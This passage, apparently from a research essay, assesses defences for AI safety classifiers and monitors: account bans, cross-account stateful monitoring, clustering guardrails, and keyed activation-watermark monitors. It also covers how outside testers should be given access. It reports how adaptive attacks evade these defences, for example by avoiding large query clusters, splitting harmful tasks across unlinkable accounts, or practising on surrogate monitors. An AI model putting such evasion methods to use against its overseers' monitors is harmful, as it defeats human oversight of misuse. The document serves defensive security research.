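The UK AI Security Institute says that its work against GPT-5's classifier used accounts exempt from bans, and that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If half of a search's 800,000 queries raised a flag, banning each account after ten flags would close 40,000 accounts. That might stop an ordinary criminal, but it might not stop a well-funded group, especially one that could buy accounts in bulk.

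### Monitoring across accounts

Fifty accounts that send variations on one prompt look suspicious together even if none does alone. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls high similarity among rejected prompts a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. A monitor doesn't have to link the prompts very reliably. If it linked only a fifth of the 99 flagged prompts, that would still be about 20, twice the limit for a single account.

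In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for cyberattacks in which an AI agent divides the work among many accounts. It scores how suspicious each conversation is, groups similar conversations from different users, and occasionally uses a language model to judge several of them together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation alone, caught at most 55% at the same false positive rate.

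The improvement was moderate, and it shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. On a commercial service, harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to 1. Brown and colleagues had not designed the monitor to catch ordinary jailbreaks, but it caught them too, because attackers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this monitor against automated attacks that could see only its verdicts. They used 35 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the defence let the request through, regardless of how a target model might have answered. When the defence judged each query separately, two attacks succeeded on 77% and 80% of the requests. When it also grouped similar queries and could block a whole group,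 the same attacks succeeded on 0% and 9%.

The improvement did not last when attackers adapted to the monitor. They either kept their queries from forming large groups or got the groups judged harmless, and they succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests. In the main test of the first approach, the attackers knew how the monitor compared texts. When they practised with different comparison software, they still succeeded 89% to 91% of the time, so hiding this part of the design lowered their success rate by at most 8 percentage points.

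Grouping also caused more false alarms. The monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the guardrail that judged each query separately. Attackers could exploit this to disrupt the service. By sending 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic, they got groups of ordinary questions blocked and raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

Sabolić and colleagues built their defence from general-purpose models rather than classifiers trained for the task, so a company's own version might do better. Their defender also had no information about accounts. The adapted attacks may still have raised thousands of flags, which a company could use to ban the accounts involved.

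Account information helps less if attackers can keep opening accounts that nobody can link to each other. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who split harmful tasks into individually acceptable requests. An attacker with a fixed plan completed 47.2% of the tasks, while one who adjusted the plan based on which requests passed completed 99.4%. None of the ten defences tested could reliably stop the attacks while refusing at most 1% of similar harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

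This is a harder problem than detecting repeated jailbreaks, because none of the requests looks harmful by itself. In both cases, a monitor cannot treat a new account as a sign of an attack if many honest customers also use new accounts. Sun and colleagues recommend measures outside the classifier, such as reliable ways to link identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

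### A secret key in place of a secret design

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to depend on a secret key, and researchers have tried to build keyed classifiers. An early example is *Sitatapatra* (2019), which put keys into image classifiers so that an attack on one copy would not transfer to a copy with a different key. An attacker who could observe one copy's inputs and outputs could still develop an attack against it.

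Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, use a key to monitor a language model. The key determines a random direction $w$ in the space of the model's activations. They fine-tune the model so that its activations point towards $w$ when it writes something harmful and away from $w$ when it writes something harmless. At each token $t$, the monitor compares the activation $h_t$ with the secret direction:

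$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot w}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The monitor averages these values over the response, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the response if the average passes a threshold.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine $c$ of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. An attacker can train a copy of the monitor with a different key, but the copy will measure alignment with a direction nearly unrelated to the original monitor's.

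Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole method and can query the target model without limit, but never learns whether the monitor raised a flag. They set every monitor to a false positive rate of 1% and measured the share of harmful responses that it missed. The table gives results for one automated attack, run once without regard to the monitor and once after practice on a surrogate:

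| Monitor | Secret key | Missed, attack ignores the monitor | Missed, attack practised on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on activations | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Yes | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the keyed monitor missed less than half as many harmful responses as any other. But practising with the wrong key made the attack less effective than ignoring the monitor, and a real attacker can choose the better option. The relevant comparison is therefore each monitor's worst result in the table, which is 68% for the keyed monitor and 88% to 93% for the others. This is still an improvement, but a much smaller one. The figures for the two open guardrails may also be too low, because the surrogate was a smaller Qwen3Guard model and a real attacker could download the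 exact guardrail.

Another test used a surrogate with both a different key and a different language model. Four kinds of attack were developed on a watermarked Mistral model and sent unchanged to a Qwen model. The attacks produced harmful answers 12% to 32% of the time with no monitor, and undetected harmful answers 0.2% to 13% of the time with the watermark.

The drop varied a lot between attacks. The rate fell only from 24% to 13% for requests translated into other languages, but from 32% to 0.5% for the automated attack. Some of the drop may come from the fine-tuning that adds the watermark, since the fine-tuned model may answer fewer of the requests.

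A developer can measure how much protection a secret key adds by generating many keys, developing attacks on some of them and testing the attacks on the rest. When Aremu and colleagues tested attacks developed on one key against a different key, the monitor missed between 24% and 59% of harmful responses, depending on the pair, and 37% on average. Developing attacks on four keys at once did not seem to help against a fifth. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks passed all four keys, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) passed the fifth.

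The watermark's key is fairly easy to replace, which is the first of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a good secret. Changing it took about four hours of fine-tuning on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, although retraining and rechecking a frontier model would take a company far more work. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on six of seven benchmarks, by at most 2.2 points.

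The other condition, that users cannot extract the secret, remains untested because the simulated attacker received no verdicts. A guardrail that blocks harmful answers reveals its verdicts to users, and even a silent monitor reveals something if the company bans the people it catches. The 37% therefore applies to a monitor that silently records misuse, and a keyed guardrail that blocks answers could do considerably worse.

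### What outside testers need

Giving testers the same access as customers makes a test realistic but usually weak. Testers may have a few weeks, while attackers can work for as long as the system is in use and share what they find. Giving testers extra access helps make up for their lack of time.

Brown and colleagues gave six testers full access to their monitor for two months, including its suspicion scores and the way it grouped conversations. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks through 1,159 user identities and exposed two faults. The monitor sometimes split one attack between neighbouring groups, which delayed the attack's review, and it kept ambiguous examples for too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to correct both. If the testers had seen only the monitor's verdicts, they would have known that some attacks succeeded but would have had trouble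 finding out why.

Different kinds of access answer different questions:

| Access for the tester | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| The component behind each refusal | Whether the guardrail or the target model stopped an attack |
| Scores and thresholds | How close a failed attack came to passing |
| A version without the classifiers | How much protection the target model provides by itself |
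| The guardrail's weights | What an attacker could do after a leak |
| Accounts exempt from bans | How the classifier holds up against a long search |
| Records of flags across accounts | Whether the company would have noticed the search |

Exempting testers from bans also removes part of the defence, so a developer should run a second test with the normal rules in force. A tester who needs 700,000 queries on an exempt account has found a real weakness in the classifier, but whether an outsider could exploit it depends on how quickly the developer would ban their accounts.

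A developer may worry that testers will leak the weights or publish instructions for attackers. It can limit these risks by choosing testers carefully, keeping the weights on its own computers, and agreeing on a delay before publication so that it can fix what they find. Hall and colleagues note that transparency in security does not require disclosing every detail to everyone. Selective access also answers Park and Park's argument about incentives, because it makes the guardrail easier for honest researchers to examine while keeping it hard for criminals.

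A developer could estimate how much protection it gets from hiding the classifier's weights and design by having two equally skilled teams attack the same guardrail with the same budget. One team would have a customer's access, and the other would have the weights and the design. The difference between their success rates would estimate the added protection against attackers of that skill and budget. The teams would have to work separately, because a tester who has studied the weights can no longer attack as an outsider would.
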